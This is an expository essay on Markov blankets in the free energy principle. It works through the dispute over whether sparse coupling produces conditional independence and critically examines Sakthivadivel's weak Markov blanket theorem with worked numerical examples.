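# Dalton Sakthivadivel's Weak Markov Blankets and the Dispute over Agent Boundaries

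## What a Markov blanket is and why the free energy principle needs one

Cells, storms and stones all exchange matter or energy with their surroundings, and it is not obvious what separates any of them from the rest of the world. One statistical answer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables between the inside of a system and its outside. Someone who knows their values learns nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made this boundary the starting point of the free energy principle, the claim that one can describe a thing that persists apart from its surroundings as if it were inferring their state. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston assumes that a thing exists only if its internal states are statistically separable from everything outside it, and takes this to imply that it has a Markov blanket.

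Researchers dispute whether real systems have such boundaries. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, defined a looser, "weak" blanket and argued that almost all sufficiently large physical systems have one. Sakthivadivel is a mathematician at the CUNY Graduate Center in New York, previously at Stony Brook University and MIT. Sakthivadivel's page, *About and Contact Information*, also lists a role as lead researcher in the theory group of the VERSES Research Lab from January 2022 to November 2025. The preprint opens with the concern that two coupled systems might exchange so much that their statistics become identical. Nobody could then tell which system a sample came from, and naming them separately would mean nothing.

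### Pearl's definition and a small example

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for graphs of probabilistic dependence. Each node in such a graph is a random variable. An arrow from one node to another means that the probability distribution of the second depends directly on the first. The first node is then a parent of the second, and the second is its child. The Markov blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents (its co-parents). Given their values, the node is independent of every other variable in the graph.

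The blanket includes a node's co-parents because fixing a child creates a dependence between its parents. Suppose that rain and a garden sprinkler can each wet a lawn, and that they occur independently. Once someone has seen that the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. Shielding rain from whatever influences the sprinkler therefore requires fixing the sprinkler as well as the lawn.

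A chain of three variables gives a numerical example of a blanket. The outside, η (eta), has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The blanket, b, is η plus independent noise of variance 1, and the inside, μ (mu), is b plus further independent noise of variance 1. The variances of η, b and μ are therefore 1, 2 and 3. The covariance of η and μ is 1, so their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Someone who sees only that μ = 3 should move their best guess for η from 0 to 1.

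Now let them see that b = 2. The best guess for η is half of b, which is 1, and it stays at 1 whether μ turns out to be 3, 0 or −10. The covariance that remains once b is fixed is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\eta,\mu \mid b) = \mathrm{Cov}(\eta,\mu) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\eta,b)\,\mathrm{Cov}(b,\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)} = 1 - \frac{1 \times 2}{2} = 0.$$

So b is a Markov blanket between η and μ. The general condition is p(η | b, μ) = p(η | b), or equivalently p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b). Sakthivadivel writes it with expected values instead of whole distributions, and assumes that the expected value determines the distribution. This makes no difference in the chain, because the variance of η given b is always one half.

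### Systems that change over time

Nothing in the chain moves. For things that do, the literature uses a stochastic differential equation, a rule that gives each variable's rate of change as the sum of a definite part, which depends on the present state, and a random part:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega.$$

Here x lists every variable of the system and its surroundings, f is the flow, and ω is noise. The matrix Γ (gamma) is a measure of the noise's strength, and the noise has covariance 2Γ.

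Take a single variable that the flow always pulls back towards zero, f(x) = −x, with Γ = 1. Any one run of this equation wanders for ever. But start a million runs, from anywhere, and after a while the histogram of their positions stops changing and settles into a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1. That unchanging distribution, p(x), is the steady-state density. Only the distribution is steady, as the individual runs keep moving. Formally, p solves the stationary Fokker–Planck equation, which requires as much probability to flow into every region as out of it:

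$$0 = \nabla \cdot \big(\Gamma \nabla p(x) - f(x)\,p(x)\big).$$

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of this density, ℑ(x) = −log p(x). It is low for states the system often occupies and high for rare ones. In the example it is x²/2 plus a constant, a bowl with its bottom at zero. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of surprisal, and each entry gives the change in the slope along one variable as another variable moves:

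$$H_{uv} = \frac{\partial^2 \Im(x)}{\partial x_u\, \partial x_v}.$$

For the three-variable chain the surprisal is ½[η² + (b − η)² + (μ − b)²] plus a constant, and differentiating twice, with the variables in the order η, b, μ, gives

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The zeros in the corners belong to the pair η and μ. Their covariance is 1 because covariance reflects both direct and indirect association, while the Hessian entry measures only the association that remains when every other variable is held fixed. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) explains that, for any Gaussian density, an entry is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given all the others. Each entry is constant in a Gaussian system but can vary from state to state in other systems, where it would have to be zero at every state for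 the same independence to hold.

The last piece of mathematics is a way of splitting the flow in two. If a system has a steady-state density, and if the matrices involved do not change from state to state, then

$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(x),$$

where ∇ℑ is the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The term −Γ∇ℑ is the dissipative part. It runs downhill on surprisal, towards likely states, while the noise keeps scattering the system back out. The term Q∇ℑ is the solenoidal part. Q is antisymmetric (flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign), and as a result this part of the motion runs along lines of equal probability, never up or down. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path, with the peak at the most probable states. When Q or Γ does vary with the state, the formula acquires correction terms.

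Two variables are enough to see the circulation. Let the surprisal be (x² + y²)/2, let Γ be the identity matrix, and let the off-diagonal entries of Q be q and −q. The equations of motion come out as

$$\dot{x} = -x + qy + \omega_x, \qquad \dot{y} = -y - qx + \omega_y.$$

With q = 0 the flow heads straight for the centre. With q = 5 it spirals in, circling much faster than it moves inwards. The steady-state density is the same round hill for every value of q. A film of the system played backwards would look statistically the same with q = 0, but with q = 5 the spiral would turn the other way. Physicists call the second case a nonequilibrium steady state, and proponents of the free energy principle associate such states with living things.

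### The partition and what it is for

The principle divides all the variables into four groups: external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ. The sensory and active states together make up the blanket, b = (s, a). Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, define the groups by what each one's flow may depend on:

$$\dot{\mu} = f_\mu(\mu, b) + \omega_\mu, \qquad \dot{a} = f_a(\mu, b) + \omega_a,$$

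$$\dot{\eta} = f_\eta(\eta, b) + \omega_\eta, \qquad \dot{s} = f_s(\eta, b) + \omega_s.$$

External states do not appear in the flow of internal or active states, and internal states do not appear in the flow of external or sensory states. Internal and external states can therefore influence each other only through the blanket.

The usual illustration is a cell. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) uses a bacillus. Its internal states are those of the cell's interior, its sensory states belong to the membrane, and its active states belong to structures beneath the membrane, such as the actin filaments that push on it. The external states are those of the surrounding fluid. A change in the fluid alters the membrane, which alters the interior, which alters the filaments, which act back on the fluid. Friston contrasts this with a candle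 flame, which he says has no blanket because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interaction almost at once.

A Markov blanket is a boundary among variables and need not coincide with a surface in space, so the membrane example is easy to picture but slightly misleading. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a physics review of the field, uses vision as its example. The position of an object is an external state, the light falling on the retina is a blanket state, and activity in the visual cortex is an internal state.

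The principle needs this partition to describe a system as performing inference, because inference requires something that models and something that is modelled. Ramstead and colleagues argue this by contradiction: if everything affected everything else directly, as in a gas, no single thing could be distinguished from its surroundings. The partition also gives each set of states a role in a statistical problem. External states are the hidden causes, blanket states are the data, and internal states hold the estimate. If the internal states carried information about the external states beyond what the blanket carries, the blanket would not be all of the data.

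In the three-variable chain, each value of b has an average external state, b/2, and an average internal state, b. A map σ (sigma) takes the average internal state to the average external state, so here σ(μ) = μ/2. In general, such a map exists only if blanket states with different average external states also have different average internal states. Through σ, each internal state corresponds to a probability distribution over external states, called q<sub>μ</sub>(η). In the chain, this is a normal distribution with mean μ/2 and variance ½. When μ equals its average for a given b, this distribution is the one Bayes's rule gives for η from the data b.

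Free energy measures the shortfall when μ is somewhere else. It is a quantity from statistics and has nothing to do with joules. Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, write it as

$$F(\mu, b) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid b)\big] - \log p(\mu, b).$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so free energy can never be lower than the surprisal in the second term. In the chain the divergence is (μ − b)²/4. Surprisal and free energy are then both lowest, for a given b, at μ = b. A system whose internal states drift towards low surprisal is also drifting towards low free energy, and minimising free energy is what statisticians do when they carry out approximate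 Bayesian inference. (The match in the chain is one of direction and resting point. The free energy slope is half as steep again.)

This is a minimal sense of "infer". A variable that tracks b with some noise qualifies, and the derivation doesn't involve thought or purpose. The 2025 paper accepts this and describes the inference as "a useful explanatory fiction" that need not be literally true of the object. That makes the principle easier to defend, but it also makes it depend mostly on the boundary. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, lists three conditions the inferential reading requires: a steady-state density over the whole configuration, conditional independence of inside and outside given the blanket, and a smooth map between their averages. Another version of the principle describes whole trajectories and doesn't need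 the steady state, but it also starts from a partition. The argument over whether blankets are common mostly concerns the steady-state version.

### Two meanings of the term

Writers on the free energy principle use "Markov blanket" for two different properties, conditional independence and the absence of direct coupling, often in the same passage. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, introduces the blanket as a statement of conditional independence, then immediately adds that it ensures internal states "are not directly coupled to external states."

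Coupling is sparse when internal and external states do not appear in each other's equations of motion. For example, the equation for an enzyme inside a cell has no term for the glucose outside it, and the equation for the glucose has no term for the enzyme. The entries of the Jacobian, J, are the first derivatives of the flow, J<sub>uv</sub> = ∂f<sub>u</sub>/∂x<sub>v</sub>, so sparse coupling means that J<sub>μη</sub> = 0 and J<sub>ημ</sub> = 0. The remaining influences can be drawn as arrows, but Friston and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that Pearl's rule, which identifies a blanket as parents, children and co-parents, does not apply directly to a flow. These arrows describe rates of change, and Pearl's rule requires arrows that describe how a joint distribution factorises.

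Conditional independence is a property of the steady-state density, and in the Gaussian case it means that H<sub>ημ</sub> = 0. A researcher could test for it without knowing the equations of motion. They would take many snapshots of the cell and its surroundings at steady state, keep only those in which the membrane and the filaments are in the same condition, and check whether the enzyme level in those snapshots still predicts the glucose outside.

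## Whether sparse coupling produces a Markov blanket

In 2013 Friston derived the free energy principle from sparsely coupled equations of motion, which he treated as a statement of the Markov blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) checked the derivation in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* and found that neither sparse coupling nor conditional independence implies the other. They also found that the central lemma is false as stated, which leaves the Bayesian interpretation without support.

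The two conditions coincide when a system has no solenoidal flow and each variable has its own independent noise. Without solenoidal flow, f = −Γ∇ℑ, and differentiating gives J = −ΓH. Independent noise makes Γ diagonal, so a zero in the Jacobian is also a zero in the Hessian. With solenoidal flow, a zero in the Jacobian need not be a zero in the Hessian, because the inside and the outside both depend on the blanket's recent past, which its present value may not fully determine.

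### A sparsely coupled system without a blanket

Biehl and colleagues prove the point with a linear system that has one variable of each kind. In the order η, s, a, μ, with Γ equal to the identity matrix, its flow is f(x) = Jx, where

$$J = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -\tfrac23 & -\tfrac23 & 0 \\ -\tfrac23 & -1 & -\tfrac23 & 0 \\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & -1 & -\tfrac23 \\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & -\tfrac23 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

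Each variable decays towards zero, and every influence of one variable on another has strength −2/3. The zeros in the top right and bottom left corners mean that μ and η have no direct effect on each other. The steady-state density is Gaussian, with Hessian

$$H = \frac{1}{255}\begin{bmatrix} 236 & 127 & 93 & -36 \\ 127 & 274 & 206 & 93 \\ 93 & 206 & 274 & 127 \\ -36 & 93 & 127 & 236 \end{bmatrix}.$$

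(The published matrix has a stray minus sign in one entry, which its symmetry and the published density both rule out.) A blanket requires a zero in the corner, and the entry there is −36/255, or −12/85. The correlation that remains between η and μ once s and a are known is

$$-\frac{H_{\eta\mu}}{\sqrt{H_{\eta\eta}H_{\mu\mu}}} = \frac{36}{236} \approx 0.15.$$

The correlation between μ and η is 0.44 before conditioning on s and a. Conditioning on this would-be blanket removes much of the association but not all of it, since also knowing μ still reduces the remaining variance in η by about 2 per cent.

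Nothing depends on the particular value −2/3. With a common strength m in its place, the same calculation gives

$$H_{\eta\mu} = -\frac{m^2(m+2)}{m^4+4}.$$

This system has a steady state only when m lies between −1 and ½, and in that range the entry is zero only at m = 0, where the variables are uncoupled. The leftover correlation does shrink quickly as the coupling weakens, and is about 0.005 at m = −0.1.

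A Markov blanket doesn't require sparse coupling either. Biehl and colleagues set the influences to −½ and then let η and μ act directly on the other half of the system, with a strength of about −0.08. The exact strength is a root of a fifth-degree equation, and at that value the corner of the Hessian is zero. The system then has a perfect Markov blanket even though its inside and outside act on each other directly.

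Statisticians have since studied the same question for their own reasons. *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions* (2024) characterises the steady-state independences that follow solely from which variables appear in which equations. The four-variable system shows that the free energy principle's pattern of coupling does not guarantee independence between inside and outside.

### The sum that has to vanish

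Heins and Da Costa worked out what else has to be true. If Q and Γ are constant, differentiating f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ gives J = (Q − Γ)H. With a single internal variable, the entry for the effect of η on μ is

$$J_{\mu\eta} = -\Gamma_\mu H_{\eta\mu} - \sum_{i \neq \mu} H_{\eta i}\,Q_{i\mu}.$$

Sparse coupling makes the left-hand side zero, and therefore

$$H_{\eta\mu} = -\frac{1}{\Gamma_\mu}\sum_{i \neq \mu} H_{\eta i}\,Q_{i\mu}.$$

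So a sparsely coupled pair is conditionally independent only if the sum is exactly zero. Each product in the sum corresponds to a path from η to μ through some variable i, made up of one statistical link and one solenoidal link.

In Biehl's system the solenoidal entries are Q<sub>ημ</sub> = 0, Q<sub>aμ</sub> = −1/8 and Q<sub>sμ</sub> = 3/8. The routes through a and s give

$$\frac{31}{85}\left(-\frac18\right) + \frac{127}{255}\cdot\frac38 = -\frac{31}{680} + \frac{127}{680} = \frac{12}{85},$$

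and the Hessian entry is −12/85, as before. The two routes have opposite signs, but one is about four times as strong as the other.

### The free energy lemma

In his 2013 argument, Friston assigns to each internal state μ a distribution q(η | μ) over external states η. According to the free energy lemma, one can always choose q so that internal states and active states a follow the gradient of a free energy, which is surprisal plus the divergence between q and the true conditional distribution of η. Friston had already written the flow as a gradient of surprisal, so when noise acts on every variable, the divergence must stay constant as μ and a change.

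That is a strict requirement. If a varies while μ and s stay fixed, the distribution q does not change, because it depends only on μ. The best guess about η given the blanket usually does change, and the divergence then changes too. Biehl and colleagues construct systems that satisfy both sparse coupling and conditional independence but have no suitable q.

Biehl and colleagues' other objection applies even when q exists. Friston inferred from the vanishing gradients that the divergence had reached its minimum, and that q therefore equalled the correct posterior. But a gradient that is zero everywhere shows only that the divergence is constant, and they give an example in which that constant can be arbitrarily large. So it doesn't follow that internal states "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference."

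Later versions of the principle, including the one built on the map σ, associate q with the average internal state given the blanket state, not the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues call this a different proposal that their technical critique does not cover, and they say the problems they found do not conclusively rule out the general idea. They still question the proposal because the average internal state is a function of the blanket state (in the three-variable chain it equals b), so it is unclear why the estimate should be credited to the internal states and not to the blanket.

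### What the 2021 reply concedes and adds

In the preprint of their reply, Friston and colleagues wrote of these observations that "some are correct and none confound the FEP". In the published version, they grant that neither condition implies the other. They say the principle applies only where a blanket emerges under sparse coupling, and that early formulations did not make this explicit.

They then add a restriction. There must be no solenoidal coupling between internal or active states on one side and external or sensory states on the other, so that Q<sub>ημ</sub>, Q<sub>ηa</sub>, Q<sub>sμ</sub> and Q<sub>sa</sub> are all zero. In a linear system this is enough. With one variable of each kind, the absence of any effect of μ on η or s becomes

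$$-\Gamma_\eta H_{\eta\mu} + Q_{\eta s}H_{s\mu} = 0, \qquad -Q_{\eta s}H_{\eta\mu} - \Gamma_s H_{s\mu} = 0.$$

Substituting one equation into the other shows that H<sub>ημ</sub> times a positive number equals zero, so H<sub>ημ</sub> must be zero. This argument does not apply to Biehl's system because its Q<sub>ηa</sub> is −3/8 and its Q<sub>sμ</sub> is 3/8.

This narrows the implication so that it holds, but does not refute the counterexample. Friston and colleagues describe the counterexamples as cases in which internal states are conditionally independent of external states, and sensory states are conditionally independent of active states. The matrix above does not fit that description because the two entries are nonzero (−36/255 and 206/255).

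The restriction is at least milder than one Friston had used before. Biehl and colleagues had shown that the four groups of states form a chain if solenoidal coupling is also absent between internal and active states and between external and sensory states. Sensory states then have no direct effect on internal states, so it is odd to call them sensory. The 2021 reply treats the chain as a special case, perhaps a common one where interactions are short-range, and in general allows sensory states to influence internal states directly.

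On the lemma, Friston and his co-authors reply that q was always meant to go with average internal states, so Biehl's derivations "can therefore be discounted". This defends the newer principle but abandons the lemma as Friston had written it. They add that the size of the divergence doesn't affect the motion as long as it is roughly constant, but they accept that nothing guarantees that it is. On where the estimate resides, they say that the inference appears only on average, and they compare this to neuroscientists averaging many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus. The comparison explains how one might observe such an average, but it doesn't show that the internal states contribute anything the blanket lacks.

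### How rare are suitable systems?

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) suggests that few systems meet the sufficient condition, which limits its usefulness. The researchers studied linear stochastic equations with weak coupling, the simplest systems that can stay out of equilibrium, because these allow exact calculation. Both the blanket and the solenoidal restriction held only in a very narrow range of parameters. To qualify, a system had to lack asymmetries between perception and action that the researchers expect in all living things. They attribute this result to loops, which let fluctuations travel around the whole system and return, creating correlations across the interface that the wiring diagram doesn't show. They expected non-linear systems to meet the conditions even less often, since their parts are more entangled.

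Aguilera and colleagues also argue that even where the free energy principle applies, it is little help in predicting how an individual organism will behave. The principle describes the average flow for a given blanket state, and this average is taken over every history that could have led to that state, whereas an actual organism has had only one. They compare this to saying that a population maximises fitness on average, which predicts little about what any one animal will do next.

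Sakthivadivel answered them in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022). He denies that missing solenoidal coupling is a strict sign of being a system, and calls the reading of the principle that requires it not completely faithful. That removes one test that linear systems were failing. But the restriction also guaranteed a blanket in the 2021 reply, and without it the sum of products has to vanish for some other reason for a blanket to exist.

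Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021) had already proposed such a reason, the sparse coupling conjecture, in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*. When one variable has no effect on another, the corresponding Jacobian entry is zero. That entry is a sum of terms involving Q, H and their rates of change, so either every term is zero or the nonzero terms cancel. In a non-linear system the terms vary from state to state, so they would need the same functional form to cancel everywhere. Friston and colleagues conjecture that this almost never happens when a system is sufficiently large and non-linear. If every term is zero, then Γ<sub>u</sub>H<sub>uv</sub> is zero, and because the noise is not zero, H<sub>uv</sub> must be zero.

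The conjecture is surprisingly strong, because it covers influences that run one way only. Consider two variables, of which y follows x and x ignores y:

$$\dot{x} = -x + \omega_x, \qquad \dot{y} = -y + x + \omega_y.$$

With Γ equal to the identity, their steady-state correlation is 0.41, and there is no third variable to condition on, so the conjecture fails here. Its proponents allow for this, since they say that cancellations predominate in linear systems. Biehl's example is another cancellation (12/85 + 31/680 − 127/680 = 0). So neither his example nor the linear results of Aguilera and colleagues refute the conjecture, but the conjecture also doesn't support claims that a small or linear system has a blanket.

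Heins and Da Costa found a further requirement in the non-linear case, that the solenoidal coupling between two variables should depend only on those two variables. If it also depends on a third, extra terms enter the equations and can break the link between coupling and independence. They think this locality is plausible for cells, neurons or animals in a group, which mostly interact with their neighbours, but they leave checking it to future work.

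### Tests on two non-linear systems

In the example that accompanied the conjecture, Friston, Heins and colleagues coupled two Lorenz systems through their first variables. A Lorenz system is a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a model of convection, and it behaves chaotically. They then replaced the equations with an approximation whose steady-state density is Gaussian, and zeros appeared in the Hessian. The two coupled variables formed a blanket between the rest of one system and the rest of the other. They claimed this result only for the approximation, not for the original equations.

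In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) returned to the original equations. Heins, who co-wrote the conjecture paper, was also a co-author of this study. They ran ten million trajectories from random starting points and sorted the results into a six-dimensional histogram with 25 bins per variable, which they used to estimate the conditional mutual information. This measures how much information the inside still gives about the outside once the blanket is known, and it is zero exactly when there is a blanket. It stayed near zero for two uncoupled Lorenz systems and was clearly above zero for the coupled pair.

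The histogram has about 244 million cells but only ten million samples, so having too few samples could have created the effect. The near-zero value in the uncoupled run suggests that it did not. The 2021 paper gives the coupling parameter as −½ and the test gives it as ½, so the two systems differ. The test is still a reason to avoid inferring blankets from a Gaussian approximation, since the Hessian of the wrong density can have zeros that the Hessian of the right one lacks.

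The other test used an Ising model, a network of spins that are each up or down and tend to align with or against the spins that influence them. The network had six spins, with no direct links between inside and outside. It had only 64 configurations, so the researchers could calculate the probabilities exactly instead of sampling. When the influences were symmetric, the model settled into equilibrium and the blanket was perfect. The researchers then drew asymmetric influences at random, 10,000 times for each setting, and varied the temperature. The conditional mutual information rose above zero and increased with distance from equilibrium, as measured by entropy production. The effect was most noticeable near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

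This is awkward for the free energy principle, whose proponents associate life with systems far from equilibrium. It also weakens the defence that earlier failures were peculiar to linear equations. But both systems have only six variables, so they do not test the conjecture in the high dimensions where it is supposed to hold. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the appeal to high dimension "remains a speculation".

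### The appeal to size

Heins and Da Costa argue that having more variables might help. Suppose interactions are local, so each variable has only a few non-zero entries in Q and in H. The sum of products is then zero unless the two lists of entries overlap. If each list has five entries placed at random, they have no overlap about 19 per cent of the time among 20 variables, and about 97.5 per cent among 1,000.

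This argument has two limitations. A sparse H already means that most pairs of variables are conditionally independent, which is close to what the argument is meant to establish. Also, the entries are not placed at random in a body with local interactions. An internal and an external variable on either side of the same patch of membrane share neighbours, so their lists are the most likely to overlap. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that the conclusion depends entirely on what one assumes about real systems, and agree with Aguilera and colleagues that sparse coupling does not in general determine whether there is a blanket.

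Ramstead and colleagues are much more confident in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, which contains the reply to Biehl that Sakthivadivel co-wrote (the weak-blanket preprint does not cite Biehl). In Section 3.4, they maintain that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets". They accept there that Biehl's results may undermine the derivation in the 2013 paper, advise people to stop citing that paper on inference or blankets, and rely on newer derivations instead.

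This is a reasonable answer about the lemma, and it agrees with how Biehl and colleagues described the scope of their critique. But Ramstead and colleagues read Biehl's results too narrowly when they say the results apply only to the 2013 derivation. The counterexample to the link between coupling and independence uses only the pattern of coupling from the 2013 paper. Biehl and colleagues also identified an error in Friston's 2019 monograph, which had claimed that one condition implies the other. A newer derivation that assumes a blanket from the start cannot show that sparse coupling produces one.

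In section 3.4, Ramstead and colleagues reply to Aguilera and colleagues that the systems in the linear study are small edge cases, comparable to damped springs, in which the average external state has no interesting motion for the internal states to track. They argue that blankets may be rare in such systems but still be everywhere in large ones, and that most physical systems are large. A teaspoon of water, for example, contains about 10<sup>23</sup> molecules. (Beren Millidge is an author of both the linear study and this reply.) The Ising results have since removed much of the force of the point about linearity. None of these tests addresses the point about size, but a large number of molecules does not by itself make a sum of products vanish. Ramstead and colleagues rely on Sakthivadivel's theorem about weak blankets for that step.

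## The weak Markov blanket and what its proof shows

Sakthivadivel posted the preprint on weak blankets on 15 July 2022 and revised it on 14 August. In the abstract, Sakthivadivel announces a proof of Friston's sparse coupling conjecture. The preprint responds to one set of critics by name, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, whose study of linear systems had found that few systems have blankets. Sakthivadivel accepts that blankets are rare in simple systems but argues that large systems are different, and thanks Miguel Aguilera in a footnote for suggesting one of the results. The preprint cites neither Biehl and colleagues nor Bruineberg and colleagues, and it is not a reply to the latter group's objection to treating a statistical blanket as a real boundary.

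### Loosening the definition

The preprint takes the sum that has to vanish and calls it the blanket index. For an external variable η and an internal variable μ, the index is

$$\mathrm{Ind} = \sum_{i \neq \eta} Q_{\eta i}\, H_{i\mu}.$$

If the two variables are sparsely coupled and Q and Γ are constant, then H<sub>ημ</sub> = Ind/Γ<sub>η</sub>. This is Heins and Da Costa's identity, written from the external variable's equation instead of the internal one's. A strict blanket requires an index of zero for every pair of internal and external variables, while a weak Markov blanket requires only a small index, so that it separates most pairs, or the pairs that matter on some timescale.

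Sakthivadivel does not say how small is small enough. Some loosening is sensible, because the slightest remaining dependence between inside and outside rules out an exact zero. A cell would still count as a separate thing even if knowing the state of its enzymes improved a guess about the glucose outside by one part in a million. But without a threshold, we can't tell whether the claim that almost every system has a weak blanket is strong or empty.

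The physical reason for loosening the definition is that organisms eat and excrete, so they are never sealed off. Sakthivadivel argues that this exchange is fast compared with changes in the variables that make the organism what it is. Those slow variables respond only to the average of the fast fluctuations, so the exchange drops out of a description on the slower timescale. Physicists call this an adiabatic approximation.

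Averaging removes fluctuations, but it doesn't always remove dependence. Suppose that a fast variable z follows a slow external variable η and drives a slow internal variable μ:

$$\tau\dot{z} = \eta - z, \qquad \dot{\mu} = -\mu + z + \omega_\mu.$$

When τ is very small, z is almost equal to η. Dropping z because it is fast then leaves μ̇ = −μ + η + ω<sub>μ</sub>, in which the outside acts directly on the inside. If η decays towards zero with its own noise, this is the one-way pair from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.41. Fast exchange averages out only if its average does not depend on slow variables across the boundary. For example, a person's weight still depends on the food supply even though it doesn't follow each meal.

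### Distinguishable systems without a blanket

The preprint opens with a concern about complete mixing, which leads to an argument that makes blankets look almost inevitable. Sakthivadivel reasons that since we can tell things apart, something must separate them statistically, and that this is a blanket.

Two variables are enough to test this:

$$\dot{x} = -x + 0.8(y - 10) + \omega_x, \qquad \dot{y} = -(y - 10) + 0.8x + \omega_y.$$

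With Γ equal to the identity, x has mean 0, y has mean 10, and each has a standard deviation of about 1.7. The two are easy to distinguish, since the rule "below 5 is x, above 5 is y" correctly classifies an unlabelled reading more than 99.8 per cent of the time. But their correlation is 0.8, so knowing one removes 64 per cent of the variance in the other, and there is no third variable to screen them from each other.

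Whether two systems are distinguishable depends on how their individual distributions compare, while a blanket concerns their joint distribution. Two fair dice, for example, have identical distributions but are fully independent.

The same pair has no solenoidal flow, so its blanket index is exactly zero, the best possible score, even though H<sub>xy</sub> is −0.8. The index measures dependence only when there is no direct coupling, but the abstract describes the systems it covers as having "controlled, but not strictly sparse" coupling. When some direct coupling remains, a small index is not enough for conditional independence, and the direct coupling must also be small.

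### The concentration theorem

The main theorem treats the n − 1 products in the index as random. Sakthivadivel assumes that they are independent, are no larger in size than some number h, and average zero. The bound h reflects the finite energy of any interaction. The zero average comes from the timescale argument, and Sakthivadivel calls it an ansatz, an assumption adopted to see where it leads.

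The largest size the index could have is then h(n − 1), which it would reach if every product were at its limit and all had the same sign. Dividing by this gives the normalised blanket index, X, which lies between −1 and 1. For a system with k external and m internal variables among its n, the theorem states that

$$P\big(\text{some pair has } |X| > \varepsilon\big) < 2km\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(n-1)\varepsilon^2}.$$

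The reasoning is the same as for coin tosses. Ten tosses often give seven or more heads, but ten thousand almost never give seven thousand or more, because extra heads and extra tails largely cancel. Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a bound for a single pair, and adding the bounds for all km pairs gives the factor in front. The proof is correct under its assumptions.

The bound is much tighter for large systems. With n = 100, split into 40 variables inside, 40 outside and 20 in the blanket, the probability that at least one pair has a normalised index above 0.5 is less than about 0.014. For a threshold of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,950, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With n = 10,000 and 4,000 variables on each side, the bound for 0.1 is about 6 × 10<sup>−15</sup>.

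The result that Aguilera suggested allows some of the products to depend on one another. It divides the exponent by χ, the number of groups needed to sort the products so that those within each group are independent. According to the preprint, this is harmless when χ is small compared with n. Yet even small values weaken the bound considerably in the last example, where χ = 2 raises it from 6 × 10<sup>−15</sup> to about 0.0004 and χ = 3 raises it above 1. A larger system would make the bound small again, but neighbouring parts of a body share influences, so independence is a substantial assumption.

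Sakthivadivel's conclusion is also broader than the assumptions support. Sakthivadivel concedes in the remark setting out the assumptions that they describe "a more particular class of complex systems" and not physical systems in general, but claims in the closing section that "generic physical systems" will have weak blankets, and that this is certain because most physical systems have processes on several scales. Having several scales does not by itself make the products independent or give them an average of zero.

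### Relative and absolute size

The larger difficulty is the division by h(n − 1). Whether two variables are conditionally independent depends on H<sub>ημ</sub>, which depends on the raw index, before any division. If each product is either h or −h at random, the typical size of the raw index is h√(n − 1). Going from 100 variables to 10,000 then cuts the typical normalised index from 0.1 to 0.01 but raises the typical raw index from about 10h to about 100h.

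Sakthivadivel offers a geometric picture that helps to explain this. The index is an inner product of two lists of numbers, and two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them is small. But the inner product is that cosine multiplied by both lengths. If the entries keep their size as the number of dimensions increases, the inner product tends to grow in magnitude, because the lengths together grow faster than the cosine shrinks.

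In a real system the raw index cannot grow forever, because it would eventually imply a correlation above 1, so something else must limit it in large systems. Interactions could weaken as the system grows, though the products would have to shrink faster than 1/√n for the raw index to vanish. Or interactions could be local, so that most products are zero. Either might well be true of cells or brains. But then weak or local interactions would explain the blanket, and the theorem does not show that a system has them.

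The four-variable system of Biehl and colleagues, for example, has a normalised index of about 0.25, if h is its largest product. Combining 250 independent copies of it into one system of 1,000 variables, with all the internal variables on the inside and all the external ones on the outside, lowers the largest normalised index to about 0.0008. Of the 62,500 pairs of internal and external variables, all but 250 are conditionally independent. The combined system has an excellent weak blanket by both criteria, a small index and the separation of most pairs.

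Yet nothing has improved, since every internal variable still has a leftover correlation of 0.15 with its external partner. The information that the internal variables carry about the external ones, beyond what the blanket provides, has grown 250-fold, from about 0.012 to 2.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Linking the copies very weakly would make them a single connected system and hardly change these numbers.

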